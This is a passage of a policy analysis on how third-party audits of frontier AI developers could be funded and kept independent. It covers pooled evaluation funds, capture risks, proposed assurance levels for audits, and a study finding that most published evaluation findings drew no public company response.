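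Koivula and Tlaie propose a voluntary fund, which the Frontier Model Forum could help start. Each leading company would contribute 0.05% of its capital spending on general-purpose AI. At mid-2025 spending levels, that would have been about $10 million to $50 million, roughly what large American companies pay for a financial audit. An independent nonprofit would run the fund, choose and pay the assessors, and move them to another company after a set period. The fund's weakness is that companies could stop contributing if they disliked the results.

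Kalkar and colleagues would require companies to pay fees into a fund for evaluations. The fund's administrator would collect the fees and invite qualified evaluators to submit bids with a written evaluation plan. A committee would compare the bids on competence before considering price, and if several evaluators were suitable, it would rotate the work or hold a competition. The company could object to an evaluator's documented conflict of interest or lack of qualifications but could not pick a replacement. The fund would pay evaluators for completing stages of the work, whatever they found. Part of the fund would pay for repeat tests, which neither the companies nor the original evaluators could veto.

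The repeat tests matter because the Gujarat experiment tested assignment, central payment and rechecking together, so it doesn't show that the first two would work without the third. Koivula and Tlaie's plan covers the first two but mentions a second check only briefly. Illinois could build on SB 315, which already charges large developers a share of the cost of running the law. The fee doesn't pay for audits, but it shows that a state can collect money from these companies without letting them decide who gets it.

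A fund can move capture, in which an overseer comes to serve the interests of those it oversees, from the evaluator to the fund's administrator. If one office assigns all the work, companies have only one office to lobby, and an evaluator that offends that office could lose all its clients at once. Kalkar and colleagues try to prevent this with published rules, fixed terms for committee members, yearly audits of the fund and a ban on companies voting on awards. They also suggest insulating the body that licenses evaluators from political changes. This would be difficult, because they want a publicly accountable body to approve the fund's budget, and the Arlington report suggests how officials might use such influence.

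Cost is a more serious objection to Kalkar and colleagues' plan than to the smaller fund. They want evaluations to cover businesses that use AI as well as those that develop it, and they propose separate bodies to license evaluators, certify staff, validate methods and settle disputes. Most of these bodies do not exist. They would have to recruit from the same small pool of experts as the evaluators, so the system could at first leave fewer people to do evaluations.

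The pool of outside evaluators is already small. *Who Funds Frontier AI Evaluations?* traced 519 evaluations in 75 system cards and found that developers had done 68% of them internally. The same outside evaluators appeared repeatedly, some with funding from developers they helped evaluate, and a few donors, companies and governments provided much of the money. A committee may therefore have nobody suitable to rotate in.

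Some critics doubt that changing who pays evaluators would be enough. In *The AI Eval Political Economy*, Leicht warns that opponents of regulation will exploit the funding and personal ties between evaluators and advocates of mandatory evaluation. He suggests that evaluators become ordinary businesses, less attached to a cause, and that government institutes and civil society groups hire them. This would separate those who call for testing from those who earn money from it. But the evaluators would still want repeat business, and a government client can also prefer certain findings.

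*why ai evaluation regimes are bad*, an essay by a writer linked to the campaign group ControlAI, objects to the whole approach. It argues that evaluations shift the burden of proof away from AI companies, because others have to show that a model is dangerous when the company should have to show that it is safe. The objection is strong against a system that treats a null result as permission to release a model. It is weaker against the Illinois audit, which does not approve releases, and against Kalkar and colleagues' plan, which lets an evaluator report that the evidence was insufficient. In that case, a regulator still has to decide whether the company may release its model without sufficient evidence.

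### Four levels of assurance

Two audits can both find no serious problem even when they are based on very different amounts of evidence. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) to indicate how much confidence an audit's conclusions deserve.

| Level | What it involves | Status |
|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | The best of current practice, with more reliance on what the company provides and a focus on particular systems | Recommended as a baseline for leading AI systems generally |
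| AAL-2 | More access to internal information, less reliance on the company's statements and a broader look at the whole company | A near-term goal for the most advanced developers |
| AAL-3 | Fewer assumptions taken on trust than at AAL-2 | Not yet feasible |
| AAL-4 | Enough evidence to rule out significant deception by the company | Not yet feasible |

A clean result from an AAL-2 audit should reassure readers more than one from an AAL-1 audit. How much more depends on how often each kind of audit catches a serious flaw. Auditors could measure this by planting known problems in a company's records. Without that measurement, readers can learn from an audit's level what the auditor was able to examine, but not how good the auditor was at finding problems.

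The levels could also mislead, because a company might advertise an "AAL-2 audit" as a safety grade even though a thorough audit can find terrible practices. Higher levels cost more, require more of the few available experts, and need deeper access, which increases the risk of leaks. Brundage and colleagues themselves worry that auditing could become "a checkbox exercise". They call for accreditation and for a body to audit the auditors, modelled on the one that oversees American accounting firms. Many of the contributors work for organisations that carry out or promote AI evaluation, including METR, Apollo Research and Transluce, and would probably benefit if governments adopted the scheme.

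AAL-4 is the level most relevant to missing results, because it would require an auditor to detect a company that was trying to hide them. Nobody can yet do this reliably, so a law written now could not sensibly require the highest levels. For the same reason, Brundage and colleagues want companies, governments and donors to pay for research and early trials.

Their proposal that audit findings should expire is easier to adopt. An auditor would list the assumptions behind a conclusion, such as the model version, and the conclusion would lapse when any of them stopped being true. Under Illinois's yearly schedule, a developer could release several new models between audits, so readers would need to know which findings still applied.

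### Whether companies act on the findings

Publishing an outside evaluation doesn't oblige anyone to fix the problems it found. In November 2026, *Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?*, from Harvard's Belfer Center, looked for public evidence that companies had responded to such evaluations. It collected 449 reports that government institutes, academics and evaluation organisations published between March 2023 and August 2026, and identified 1,120 separate findings in them.

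The researchers then narrowed these down to 211 unfavourable findings about identifiable models or developers that might pose a credible hazard under the developers' own safety frameworks. Of these, 179 met criteria for significant risk that the researchers had set in advance. They searched for a specific and proportionate response to each, such as a change to the model, a new safeguard or a limit on access. A response counted only if the company had documented it publicly and explicitly attributed it to the finding.

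They found no such response to 154 of the 179 findings, or 86%. Governments visibly responded only slightly more often. The researchers documented some effect on policy for 40 of the 211 findings, and only one case involved binding action.

The 86% may include findings that companies acted on, because a developer that quietly repaired a flaw, or announced the repair without crediting the evaluator, would count as having given no response. If companies had fixed half of the 154 problems in this way, the share left without a fix would be 43%. Companies also had little time to respond to the reports from the summer of 2026. The researchers could count only published findings, so the study can't show what happened to those in reports like the one from Arlington.

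The lack of public responses is evidence that outsiders usually can't tell whether a company has acted. The Belfer Center paper recommends formal procedures for response, repair and follow-up, drawing on the oversight of food, drugs, energy, transport and finance. Its first author, Stephen Casper, also contributed to *Frontier AI Auditing*, so he already favoured stronger oversight. But the lack of responses is a problem even for someone who trusts the companies, and a developer that had repaired every flaw would currently get little credit for it.

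Kalkar and colleagues outline such a procedure. The company would either correct a problem or give reasons for disputing it, and the evaluator would then retest the system and check that the correction hadn't caused new faults. Unresolved disputes would stay in the record. The Illinois law requires auditors to recommend improvements but doesn't require developers to respond. The state could require developers to publish a reply to each recommendation, which the next year's auditor could check.
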